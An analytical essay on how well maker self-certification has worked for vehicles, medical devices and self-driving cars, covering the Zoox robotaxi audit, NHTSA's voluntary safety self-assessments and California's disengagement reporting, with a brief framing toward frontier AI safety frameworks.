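# Self-certification of new automated technologies: the record in vehicles, medical software and drones, and what it implies for frontier AI

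## What self-certification is, and how to judge its record

Self-certification is a form of product regulation in which the maker declares that its product meets the applicable rules and may then sell it without prior approval. American carmakers self-certify, as do the makers of many drones, some medical devices, and most toys and household electronics sold in the European Union. Public authorities still write or endorse the rules, and they can investigate, impose fines or order a recall once the product is on sale.

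Self-certification suits products like brake hoses and kettles, because any competent laboratory can repeat the tests. It now also covers products whose behaviour depends on software. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) do something similar. They write safety frameworks that set out which capabilities they treat as dangerous, test their own models, and publish the results in system cards. Cars, medical software and drones provide some evidence of how far to believe makers who vouch for their own products.

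### Four routes to market

Self-certification has three common alternatives. In third-party assessment, a body independent of the maker (a "notified body" in EU law) tests the product or audits the maker's work. In type approval, an authority examines a product design and approves it before sale. Delegated certification, used in aviation, is a hybrid in which some of the company's own staff are authorised to act on the regulator's behalf.

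| Route | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who signs | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | An authority or a standards body | The maker, or a laboratory it hires | The maker | The authority, through sampling, investigations and recalls |
| Third-party assessment | An authority or a standards body | The independent body, or the maker under its audit | The body issues a certificate; the maker usually still signs a declaration | The authority, and often the body through repeat audits |
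| Type approval | An authority | The authority, or a laboratory it designates | The authority | The authority, which also checks that production matches the approved design |
| Delegated certification | An authority | The maker | Company staff, using the regulator's powers | The regulator, which also supervises those staff |

Real arrangements are less clear-cut than this. A maker typically chooses and pays its notified body, so the body's independence is a matter of degree. An authority that grants type approval examines a sample and relies on the maker to build the rest to match. Under delegation, the person who signs for the government is paid by the company, as happened with much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX.

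US road vehicles are the clearest large example of self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each maker tests its vehicles and certifies that they comply. James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, said around the start of 2021 that the federal government, unlike many others, does no "type approval" of vehicles, and that the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. Everything else is subject to a general rule against unreasonable risk to safety, which NHTSA enforces by investigating defects and requiring recalls. Its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

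Products can qualify for the EU's CE mark through self-certification or with outside assessment, depending largely on their risk. Legislation sets the essential requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail in harmonised standards, whose use the European Parliament (2025) describes as voluntary. For most lower-risk products, the maker does the testing and signs a declaration of conformity, stating that the product meets named rules. For riskier products, including much medical software, a notified body must also assess the product or the maker's quality system. Both groups carry the mark, and the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reports that consumer organisations worry the public takes it for a seal of quality. National authorities then carry out market surveillance by checking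 products already on sale and sometimes buying samples to test. Mondaca Gherardelli (2026), writing for the industry association Orgalim, judged that this surveillance "is still not working as it should". Industry also has reason to complain, because firms that pay for proper testing lose sales to firms that skip it. The European Commission has announced reviews of its standardisation, product and surveillance rules, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as a single package, the "European product act".

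The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most US medical devices that carry real risk before they are sold. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) describes the review routes. High-risk (class III) devices need premarket approval. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices need 510(k) clearance, named after its section of the statute. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing and show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no such equivalent can use a "De Novo" request. Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from 510(k), though other controls still apply, according to the FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions*. This exempt group is the part of the system that resembles self-certification, because the maker determines for itself that its product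 falls in an exempt category, registers, lists the device and starts selling.

AI-enabled medical devices in the United States mostly go through FDA review, so it is a mistake to describe them in general as self-certified. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of such devices, with decisions from September 1995 to June 2026. The FDA had cleared 1,553 of them (96.2%) through 510(k), granted 40 De Novo requests and given 21 premarket approvals. Every entry has an FDA submission number, so the list omits devices that never needed a submission, and the FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. The unreviewed group may also be growing. In January 2026 the agency said it would ease enforcement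 for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, as the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported. Clearance is also not a very demanding test. Sarata recounts that the Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that devices on the 510(k) route were not getting a thorough evaluation of safety and effectiveness.

### The case for self-certification

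The most obvious argument for self-certification is speed. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA's median review time was 134 days for a 510(k), 264 days for a De Novo request and 349 days for a premarket approval, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*. A maker that certifies its own product can ship it the day it signs the certification. Not every change to a cleared device requires a new submission, but when a product improves through frequent updates, even an occasional four-month wait hurts both the maker and the patients or drivers who have to wait for the improvement.

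Another consideration is who has the expertise. Owens observes that industry pioneered almost every major safety invention in cars, and that NHTSA adopted them later. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, is an example. NHTSA (2020) traces its development to the late 1980s. Three manufacturers had fitted it to some of their vehicles by 1995, and 29% of model-year 2006 vehicles sold in the US had it by the time the agency proposed a standard. If makers had needed permission first, NHTSA would have had to understand and approve the technology more than a decade before it proposed that standard. The example also shows a limit of relying on industry, since 71% of vehicles sold that model year still lacked the technology.

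Self-certification also saves public money, because the maker pays for testing and the authority can focus on products where it suspects problems. The FDA regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, according to Sarata, and reviewing every bandage would take up staff the agency needs for pacemakers. Self-certification can also keep liability clear, because a maker that certifies its own product cannot cite government approval in its defense. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a device bars many injury claims under state law.

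Regulators often add that writing standards for immature technology is dangerous. NHTSA's example is a truck-braking standard that required much shorter stopping distances than trucks of the time could achieve. Manufacturers responded with new brakes and antilock devices that proved unreliable, some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and a federal appeals court invalidated the requirements. This is a fair argument for waiting to write standards, but it has little bearing on who should certify compliance, because a type-approval authority would be just as short of a good standard to apply.

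Owens notes that the US road death rate fell from 4.74 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 to 1.1 in 2019. He credits changes in social norms and driving laws as well as safer vehicles, so the decline shows little more than that large safety gains are possible under self-certification.

What makes the American system defensible, to my reading of Owens's own account, is a condition that Congress attached to it.

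Any standard must include objective, repeatable test procedures, so that, as he puts it, anyone in the world with the means could run the test and see whether a vehicle passes. A maker that signs a false certificate therefore risks being caught by anyone who buys the product and tests it. That risk is lower when no such test exists or when the authority rarely checks.

### What makers state, and how automation strains it

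Makers produce three kinds of statement. A declaration states that a product meets a named standard, and it is either true or false. A narrative account describes how the company designs, tests and monitors for safety. Examples include the voluntary safety self-assessments that NHTSA invites from developers of self-driving cars. Outsiders can rarely prove such an account false, and its usual defects are vagueness and omission. In a harm report, the maker tells the authority about a crash, injury or malfunction after sale. NHTSA has required these reports for crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The main difficulty with harm reports is usually determining how many events are missing.

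Automation reduces how much of a product's safety a manufacturer's declaration covers. NHTSA wrote in 2020 that a performance standard for driving software was premature, and that no physical obstacle course would come close to replicating the situations such software has to handle. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found no standardised way to evaluate the safety of systems from Level 2, where a human must supervise constantly, to Level 4, where the car drives itself within set limits. A maker can therefore truthfully certify a self-driving car's brakes and seat belts without certifying how well it drives. Standards written for human drivers also leave room to argue over what compliance means, as in the dispute over Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel.

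Narrative accounts go out of date. NHTSA pointed out that the conditions in which a car can drive itself could be entirely different after years of updates from what they were at certification. The Congressional Research Service raises a related problem with counting miles driven without a crash, because updated software may perform differently from the version that drove those miles.

With harm reports, the difficulty is that the maker holds the best evidence and has the most to lose from it. The maker can often tell from its logs whether the software was steering in the seconds before a crash, while a police officer at the roadside sees only the wreck. Authorities can also struggle to obtain the product. NHTSA buys vehicles independently when it develops a standard, but in 2020 no vehicle with an automated driving system was on sale in the United States. Logs do allow a willing maker to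 report in far more detail than a carmaker could in the 1970s.

### Judging a record

The first tests of any statement are whether it was true, complete and on time. A declaration is true if a competent tester gets the result the maker claimed. Completeness matters most for narrative accounts, where a company can describe its successful tests accurately and leave out the failures. Lateness matters most in reports of harm, because a dangerous product stays in use while the regulator is unaware of the danger.

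Candid reporting is accurate, complete and timely disclosure, including of facts that hurt the discloser. Box-ticking means producing the required document without the testing, accuracy or disclosure that should support it. Plenty of behaviour is neither. For example, an engineer can test carefully, get the answer wrong and honestly make a false declaration. A maker that ran no tests is still box-ticking, even though the declaration it signs may happen to be true.

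It also matters who found the error and what followed. When a maker catches and reports its own mistake, self-certification is working roughly as its defenders promise, even though the report adds a failure to the public record. If a laboratory, a journalist or a lawsuit reveals the mistake instead, the maker either did not look for it or did not disclose it. The consequences, whether a recall, a fine, a quiet correction or nothing, determine what a maker risks by making another false statement.

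All of this applies only to errors that somebody found, and those are a biased sample. If makers sign N declarations, a share f of them is false, and checks expose each false one with probability d, then the expected number of known failures is N × f × d. Estimating f from that number requires some idea of d. For example, 20 exposed failures among 10,000 declarations could mean that about 40 were false (0.4%) if checks catch half of all false declarations, or about 2,000 (20%) if they catch one in a hundred.

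The bias also distorts comparisons. An industry under a diligent regulator will show more failures than an equally careless one that nobody inspects, and a crash draws an investigation, while a slightly inaccurate diagnostic tool may never be noticed. Other selection effects make self-certification look worse than it is. Authorities tend to test products they already suspect, so a high failure rate in their samples, as with drones, need not hold for the whole market, and nobody writes up the thousands of accurate declarations. Random samples with a known denominator would resolve much of this uncertainty, but they are scarce. Products that an authority reviewed in advance also have undetected errors, so a short list of scandals is no better proof of safety under type approval than under self-certification.

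## Zoox certifies a robotaxi without a steering wheel

Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, builds a small electric vehicle in which passengers sit facing each other. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and it can travel in either direction. On 30 June 2022 the company attached a label stating that the vehicle met all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and in July it announced the certification. Other developers that wanted to leave out the controls had generally asked NHTSA for an exemption. NHTSA later called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying instead.

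### What a carmaker has to certify

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires a new vehicle to comply with every applicable standard and, separately, to carry the maker's certification that it does. A maker may not issue the certification if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certification is materially false or misleading. The maker does not have to send NHTSA any test results.

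A carmaker can therefore take reasonable care and still be wrong. It may then escape a fine, but it must recall the vehicles and fix them free of charge.

NHTSA (2020) explained what reasonable care involves in a notice published that December. Most standards contain a performance requirement and a procedure for testing it. NHTSA has to follow the procedure when it checks a car, but the maker may rely on a different test, a computer simulation or an engineering analysis. NHTSA had taken this view since the early 1970s but departed from it in a 2016 letter to Google, writing that a maker could not certify a vehicle unless the agency had a way to verify compliance.

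Standard No. 126, on electronic stability control, limits how far a car may spin or slide during a sharp manoeuvre, and the test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. NHTSA cannot run that test on a car without a steering wheel, so under the 2016 letter the maker could not certify the car even if its stability control worked perfectly. The 2020 notice withdrew that part of the letter. A maker can now certify by simulating the manoeuvre, or by steering the car some other way, if the results reasonably show that the car performs as required.

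This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the safeguard that outsiders can repeat the test. NHTSA acknowledged in the notice that independent testing had long been "a backbone" of its enforcement. For vehicles it cannot fully test, the agency said it would rely on partial tests, visual inspection and close review of the manufacturer's own evidence.

### Pedals, wipers and the missing driver

The 2020 notice let makers choose how to prove compliance, but it did not let them omit equipment that a standard expressly requires. NHTSA's example was Standard No. 135, which requires a foot control for the brakes. The agency wrote that a maker could not certify a vehicle without a brake pedal and would need an exemption until the rule changed. Zoox disagreed in a public comment in January 2021, so it knew the agency's position when it certified its vehicle about 18 months later.

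Zoox (2022) defended the certification in a sworn reply to NHTSA. It said that where a standard could be read to require particular hardware, it had considered the requirement's safety purpose, its origins and NHTSA's reasons for adopting it. Zoox cited NHTSA's treatment of hybrid cars, whose engines restart by themselves while the car is in gear. Read literally, Standard No. 102 prohibited this, but in 1999 NHTSA interpreted the rule as covering only starts by the driver, and said it would update the text later. Under the same reasoning, the purpose of the brake rule would be that a vehicle can stop and that of the wiper rule that the driver can see, so a robotaxi that brakes by computer and sees through cameras and lasers would satisfy both. The public copy of the reply omits Zoox's detailed answers on individual standards, so it is hard to know how far the company took this argument.

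The strength of the argument that a rule doesn't apply to a vehicle without a steering wheel depends on the rule's wording. Standard No. 101 requires certain controls to be within the driver's reach, and federal regulations define a driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". A vehicle with no steering control has no driver under that definition, so its maker can plausibly argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

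The wiper rule, Standard No. 104, is much less flexible and does not mention a driver: "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system." Zoox had written on Twitter that cars have wipers to keep the view clear in rain and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue". But in its sworn reply, the company said it had chosen to classify the vehicle as a passenger car.

The hybrid precedent is also weak because the regulator reinterpreted its own rule in 1999, whereas Zoox reinterpreted the brake rule on its own, after the regulator had publicly rejected that reading.

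Most of the certification did not depend on this dispute. Zoox reported that it could assess 20 standards with NHTSA's published procedures, four with minor adjustments to those procedures, and three with its own methods of applying the controls. It hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses. If that account is accurate, Zoox made a serious effort to assess its vehicle against the standards.

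### The audit

Public materials depicting the vehicle first made NHTSA suspicious, according to its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025). On 6 September 2022, less than ten weeks after the certification, the agency issued *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc.*, with 20 requests that Zoox had to answer under oath. NHTSA asked whether the vehicle had a driver, how Zoox had decided which end was the front, and how a vehicle with no apparent brake pedal could comply with Standard No. 135. Failing to answer fully or truthfully could cost the company up to $24,423 a day.

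Zoox replied in November. On 11 February 2023 it carried passengers on a public road for the first time, on an employee shuttle in Foster City, California. InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut* reports that Zoox relied on its own certification to get the state permit. The certification therefore mattered outside the federal system too, because California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards.

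NHTSA opened a formal audit on 3 March 2023. It planned to examine how far the certification rested on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on Zoox's own decisions that certain standards did not apply, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023). The audit covered one vehicle when it opened and 64 by the time it closed.

In 2024 three NHTSA employees visited a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. The agency inspected two vehicles, and in December it sent Zoox a report listing eight standards the vehicles apparently did not meet. The missing items included the brake pedal, rearview mirrors, wipers and defoggers. The missing steering wheel was not a violation, because NHTSA had changed the relevant rules in 2022. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained it from state regulators. The Post's account appeared in The Philadelphia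 Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors* (2025).

The inspectors also found that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass, which could pose a risk in a crash. This finding differs from the others because the absence of a driver does not obviously excuse it, since the robotaxi still has passengers. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called it "a big screwup" and said it raised the question of what else only crash tests would reveal. Zoox's public statement listed mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal as the subjects of its recent discussions with NHTSA, and did not mention glass. The glass may no longer have been under discussion by then, but anyone relying on the statement would have thought the dispute was only about equipment for human drivers.

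Zoox asked for an exemption on 5 June 2025. Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and said it understood that its robotaxis would keep running while NHTSA considered the request. NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with all the standards. The agency closed the audit the same day. Its closing summary records no recall, fine or final decision that Zoox had broken the law.

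### The exemption route

Zoox had reasons to self-certify its robotaxi in 2022 rather than request an exemption. Lincoln Daily News reported at the time that co-founder Jesse Levinson described self-certification as a higher bar that made the company liable for the vehicle's safety. An exemption also usually limits the number of vehicles, according to the same report. General Motors and Ford had requested exemptions to deploy vehicles without steering wheels or brake pedals, but the requests lingered for years before the companies withdrew them (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA had exempted a low-speed vehicle made by Nuro in 2020, but as of March 2025 it had never exempted an autonomous passenger vehicle.

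NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the two kinds of exemption the law provides. One is the special exemption, which NHTSA grants by letter and which permits noncompliant vehicles for purposes such as research and demonstrations. Under its programme for automated vehicles, the agency granted special exemptions to more than 460 imported vehicles between 2016 and 2025. Until April 2025 only imported vehicles were eligible, so a company building robotaxis in California could not get one. NHTSA then opened the programme to American-built vehicles, and Zoox applied six weeks later.

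A general exemption allows a maker to sell noncompliant vehicles or deploy them commercially. The maker has to establish one of four statutory grounds, and NHTSA must invite public comment before deciding. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving its demonstration exemption. It argued that complying with eight standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. According to NHTSA's account of the application in the Federal Register (2026), aspects of the design, such as the missing brake pedal, preclude certification, although Zoox had labelled the robotaxi as certified in June 2022.

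NHTSA granted the application in July 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Vimal (2026) reported that the company planned to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, though Smart Cities Dive noted that Zoox was still working with Nevada and California regulators to meet their requirements for paid rides.

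The agency also changed how general exemptions work. Previously, any conditions it attached were fixed for the life of the vehicle. It can now issue "operational authorizations", which set terms for a particular maker's current technology and can change as the software does. Another rule issued in July 2026 lets the agency extend a commercial exemption to vehicles built before it was granted, which could help a company with an existing fleet.

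A company that applies for an exemption must disclose far more than one that certifies its vehicles. Zoox submitted nine appendices and answered NHTSA's questions about its driving software, which no standard covers. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, uses modified ordinary cars that keep their human controls, so it does not need this review. Oddly, then, driving software gets more federal scrutiny when the vehicle has no brake pedal. Oversight of how well either company's vehicles drive is left mostly to voluntary safety reports and crash reporting.

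### Did self-certification work?

There is a reasonable case that it did. NHTSA questioned the claim within weeks, before the vehicle had carried passengers on public roads, and the fleet was still small when the audit ended. Zoox had not hidden anything about the basic design. It told NHTSA in spring 2022 that it was going to certify the vehicle and invited officials to visit. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, said the inspection findings did not necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe.

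But this claim was unusually easy to catch, because Zoox had published pictures of a vehicle with no pedals and issued a press release saying that it complied. The case is therefore very weak evidence of how likely less visible errors are to be caught. The problem with the glass is better evidence, and NHTSA documented it only after a physical inspection, well over a year after the certification.

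The correction was also slow. Zoox's statements of compliance stood for just over three years. The audit alone took 29 months, 11 months beyond the upper end of NHTSA's usual range, even though the agency had answered the brake-pedal question in print before Zoox certified anything. The states did not act quickly on the inspection report either. California's motor vehicle department noted that the federal review was continuing, and Nevada's said it had taken no action based on the report.

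Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the delay, since the inspectors needed little more than hand tools. More likely, NHTSA did not want any of the available outcomes. A recall could have taken a vehicle off the road without evidence that it drove dangerously, while accepting the certification would have let makers overrule the text of a standard. The demonstration exemption gave NHTSA another option once American-built vehicles became eligible. The new administration's enthusiasm for self-driving cars probably helped too, and the available documents do not show which factor mattered more.

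On balance, the case counts against self-certification as a way to correct a disputed claim, although self-certification did bring the dispute to light. The incentives it created are especially concerning. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ...". Zoox operated on public roads for about two and a half years under its own reading of the rules, then received the first demonstration exemption for an American-built vehicle. General Motors and Ford asked for permission first and did not receive it, although they may have had other reasons to withdraw.

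Zoox's candor is harder to judge. It had publicly stated its disagreement with NHTSA, but it labeled the vehicle simply as compliant. A passenger or state official reading the label could not tell that the claim depended on a contested legal theory.

NHTSA never ruled on that theory, so another manufacturer could still try it. The agency has proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from the wiper and defroster standards, and in June 2026 it proposed separate braking requirements for them. If it adopts those changes, a company in Zoox's position could truthfully certify that a vehicle without wipers or a brake pedal complies with these standards.

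## Voluntary safety reports from self-driving car developers

Since September 2017, NHTSA has encouraged self-driving car developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment that discusses, among other things, how well their software drives. Zoox's certification did not cover how well its software drives.

The agency's guidance lists 12 subjects. Five concern driving: system safety, the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, how it detects and responds to objects, how it reaches a safe state when something fails, and how the company validates the vehicle's performance. The other seven are the interface with people, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education and compliance with the law.

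A company does not have to address any of the safety subjects NHTSA suggests. "There are no stipulations regarding format or publication", NHTSA wrote in 2018, and a developer that publishes nothing faces no penalty. The agency provided a template but worked through only one subject in it, the crashworthiness of a fictitious vehicle. Crashworthiness was an easy choice because federal standards already include crash tests.

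NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that no single standard exists for judging a company's methods, so each company is free to devise its own. The agency said it encourages companies to publish their reports to support public trust and confidence in automated vehicles. A company writing for that purpose has little reason to dwell on its failures. However, states that require permits do review the reports before issuing one.

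### Who published

When the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog released *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* a few months after the guidance, only Waymo had published a report. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said Waymo's document read "more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment", though he gave the company some credit for publishing anything. By June 2019, NHTSA listed 16 reports.

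NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a February notice, gives a fuller count. The agency identified 59 developers and found that 27 had published something. It was not aware that any of the 27 had updated its full report.

NHTSA was probably wrong about the updates. Waymo (2017) cited 3.5 million test miles on real roads when it announced its first report, and more than 20 million in the edition it published three years later (Waymo 2020). NHTSA's table also dates only two reports to 2018 and 2019, although at least 16 existed by mid-2019. Most likely, the table dates the version online at the time of the count, and several companies had replaced older versions. If so, NHTSA was not following the reports closely enough to notice the replacements.

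The index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page now lists 26 companies, with a disclaimer that inclusion is not federal endorsement or approval. NHTSA has removed nine others, including Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and TuSimple, because their links had gone dead. The index links to companies' own websites, so it no longer leads to a report once the company takes it down. Tesla and BMW appear on neither list, although NHTSA's website once carried BMW's report.

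In 2025 NHTSA also cut the number of reports it expects each year from 20 to 4 in its official paperwork estimate. It assumes that each report takes about 600 hours, including 90 on validation, and costs $70,596 in labour. That is little for a company building self-driving cars, so cost probably doesn't explain why 32 developers had published nothing. NHTSA pointed to the maturity of the companies and their technology. An equally good explanation is that companies face no consequences for not publishing.

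### Claims that nobody can prove wrong

NHTSA's guidance on validation suggests a mix of simulation, track tests and road tests, run by the company or an independent third party. It sets no pass mark, so a developer can follow the guidance without reporting any results.

Waymo's 2020 safety report cites 20 million miles driven on roads and more than 15 billion in simulation. These figures measure how much testing Waymo did. To judge the car's safety, a reader would also need to know how often the software failed during those miles and what failure rate Waymo was prepared to accept.

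BMW's report covered a Level 3 system, in which the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car asks. How long the driver has to respond is crucial for such a system. *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy think tank, rated the report among the most thorough to date but found that BMW gave this time only as "several seconds". Other companies' reports had not specified a handover procedure either, according to Eno. BMW wrote that it was testing the concept in "numerous studies" with people unfamiliar with automated driving. If BMW had committed to a specific time, such as eight seconds, anyone with the car and a stopwatch could have checked it. BMW had a fair reason for not giving a final figure, because it was still developing the system, but it then needed to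 publish one in a later report.

Two of the 27 developers offered only a web page with no structured assessment. NHTSA's index lists only company names, so readers have to open each link to tell a thorough report from a token one.

Eno's analysis also contains the best defence of the scheme, that the reports had generally grown fuller over time. Fuller reports help readers understand how a system works, but they are less useful for judging whether it is safe, since even BMW's unusually full report left out the handover time.

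The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supported continuing the reports but objected to their structure. In its comments to NHTSA, it wrote that the agency does not ask companies to plan for sharing data that "could validate or contradict safety claims". It wanted each company to describe how and where it would publish data on its crashes and mileage. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, pointed to the board's standing recommendations that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them continuously. NHTSA made no changes, replying that it was only renewing the existing collection and that the 2017 guidance takes a voluntary approach.

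Waymo has since done roughly what IIHS asked for, outside the self-assessment scheme. On a public data page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crash record with that of human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS was able to do an analysis because Waymo shared its mileage, and that other companies do not share theirs. The federal crash reports required under the Standing General Order do not include mileage, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates for those companies. Voluntary disclosure has produced very good data from one company, which presents its record as better than human driving.

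### California's compulsory count

California has required annual reports from companies testing automated vehicles since 2014. Each company had to state its test mileage and "disengagements". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation".

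Companies decided for themselves which takeovers by test drivers to report. In November 2017 someone in San Francisco wrote on Twitter that a test car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, had run a red light. Cruise told Jalopnik that the light had changed while the car was on the crosswalk, and that the test driver took over to avoid blocking it (*California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*). Cruise said it left the takeover out of its annual report because nothing had failed and there was no immediate safety need. The rule can reasonably be read that way, but another company could just as reasonably have reported the takeover.

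Cruise may have had many more safety-related takeovers than it reported. It reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. Someone involved in the testing told The Information, a technology news outlet, that four or five safety-related takeovers in several dozen miles was normal. At that rate, 2,300 miles would produce well over a hundred. This is one anonymous person's recollection, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of driving, but under the rule, outsiders had no way to work out which was right. Companies also differed on simpler matters, such as whether to count disengagements at the start or end of a drive, which Nvidia did and Nissan did not.

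Apple is the clearest example because it changed its definition of a disengagement partway through a reporting period and told the DMV. According to AppleInsider, Apple first counted every time a driver took over or the software handed back control. From July 2018 it counted only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation.

| Apple's reporting period | Miles driven autonomously | Disengagements counted | Per 1,000 miles |
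|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | about 3,110 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | about 0.5 |

Apple's reported takeover rate fell by a factor of about 6,200 under the new definition. Its cars may also have improved, but nobody can separate that improvement from the effect of the new definition. Apple had sensibly told its test drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities. Because it counted all those takeovers, press coverage suggested that it might have the worst self-driving cars in California. Any company deciding how to interpret the rule could see that counting fewer takeovers would help it avoid such coverage.

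A uniform definition would have fixed only part of the problem. Some companies test on harder streets than others. Drivers may also intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the software stays the same, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that regulators collect such data for monitoring, and that a fair comparison also requires matching driving conditions and opportunities for failure.

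Hardly anyone involved defended the disengagement numbers as a way to rank companies. Claims Journal (2020) quoted a DMV spokesman saying that the state did not intend them to compare companies, and Cruise's founder calling them "woefully inadequate" for most other uses. Waymo also dismissed the metric, and its objection deserves more weight than Cruise's because Waymo had scored well on it. In 2017 Waymo reported 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles, compared with about 0.8 for Cruise.

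Mandatory reporting had some benefits. Companies had to file reports if they wanted to test in California, whereas fewer than half of the developers NHTSA identified had published a self-assessment. The mileage figures were also useful. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) combined California mileage and crash data to compare driving within San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per million miles than Uber's human drivers, and Cruise's had more. The samples were too small to settle which was safer, but the comparison used similar streets and counted crashes, which are harder to exclude by definition than disengagements.

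But a mandate without a common measure can mislead readers more than a vague narrative does, because they are more likely to rank companies by a rate given to two decimal places than by a brochure. Here, such a ranking favoured the companies that counted the fewest events. The DMV also seems to have done little to enforce the definition. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only two companies that the department has acted against, Pony.ai and Cruise, and both cases began with crashes or other incidents on the road.

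### What California now requires

The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in regulations adopted on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* said the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. It also described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary ones. The rule's text was narrower, and Cruise had read it more narrowly still, so after more than a decade of reports the regulator and the companies did not agree on what had to be counted.

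Hard braking is the best-defined of the new measures. A company must report when a test vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. With a definition this precise, two companies with identical logs should report the same events. Companies must also report when a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it. The DMV previously learned of these cases only from social media and the news.

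Another new category leaves more room for judgement. Companies must report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. Industry commenters had asked for this measure instead of disengagements, to avoid reporting routine takeovers. Cruise's takeover at the crosswalk would probably still go unreported, because the company said nothing had malfunctioned.

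The rules also close a large gap in coverage. Under the old system, companies stopped reporting disengagements and mileage to the DMV for vehicles operating under a commercial deployment permit, so the state received less data just as the public started riding in the cars. Companies must now report mileage, system failures and stuck vehicles in commercial service as well, but not hard braking.

### Proposals for a compulsory safety case

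A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a self-assessment, it requires the company to state a conclusion and show how its evidence supports it. California's 2026 rules require companies to prepare a safety case as part of the permit process, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each company must also complete 50,000 test miles at each phase for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one.

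California requires companies to submit only a description of the safety case, not all the evidence. After industry comments, the DMV also loosened the definition of a safety case by removing the words "completed" and "compliance with", reasoning that a safety case keeps changing and that there is no single overarching standard. NHTSA gave much the same reason for leaving its self-assessments open-ended. The important difference is that the DMV reviews the description before it grants a permit, and can later demand information about incidents or restrict a company's fleet.

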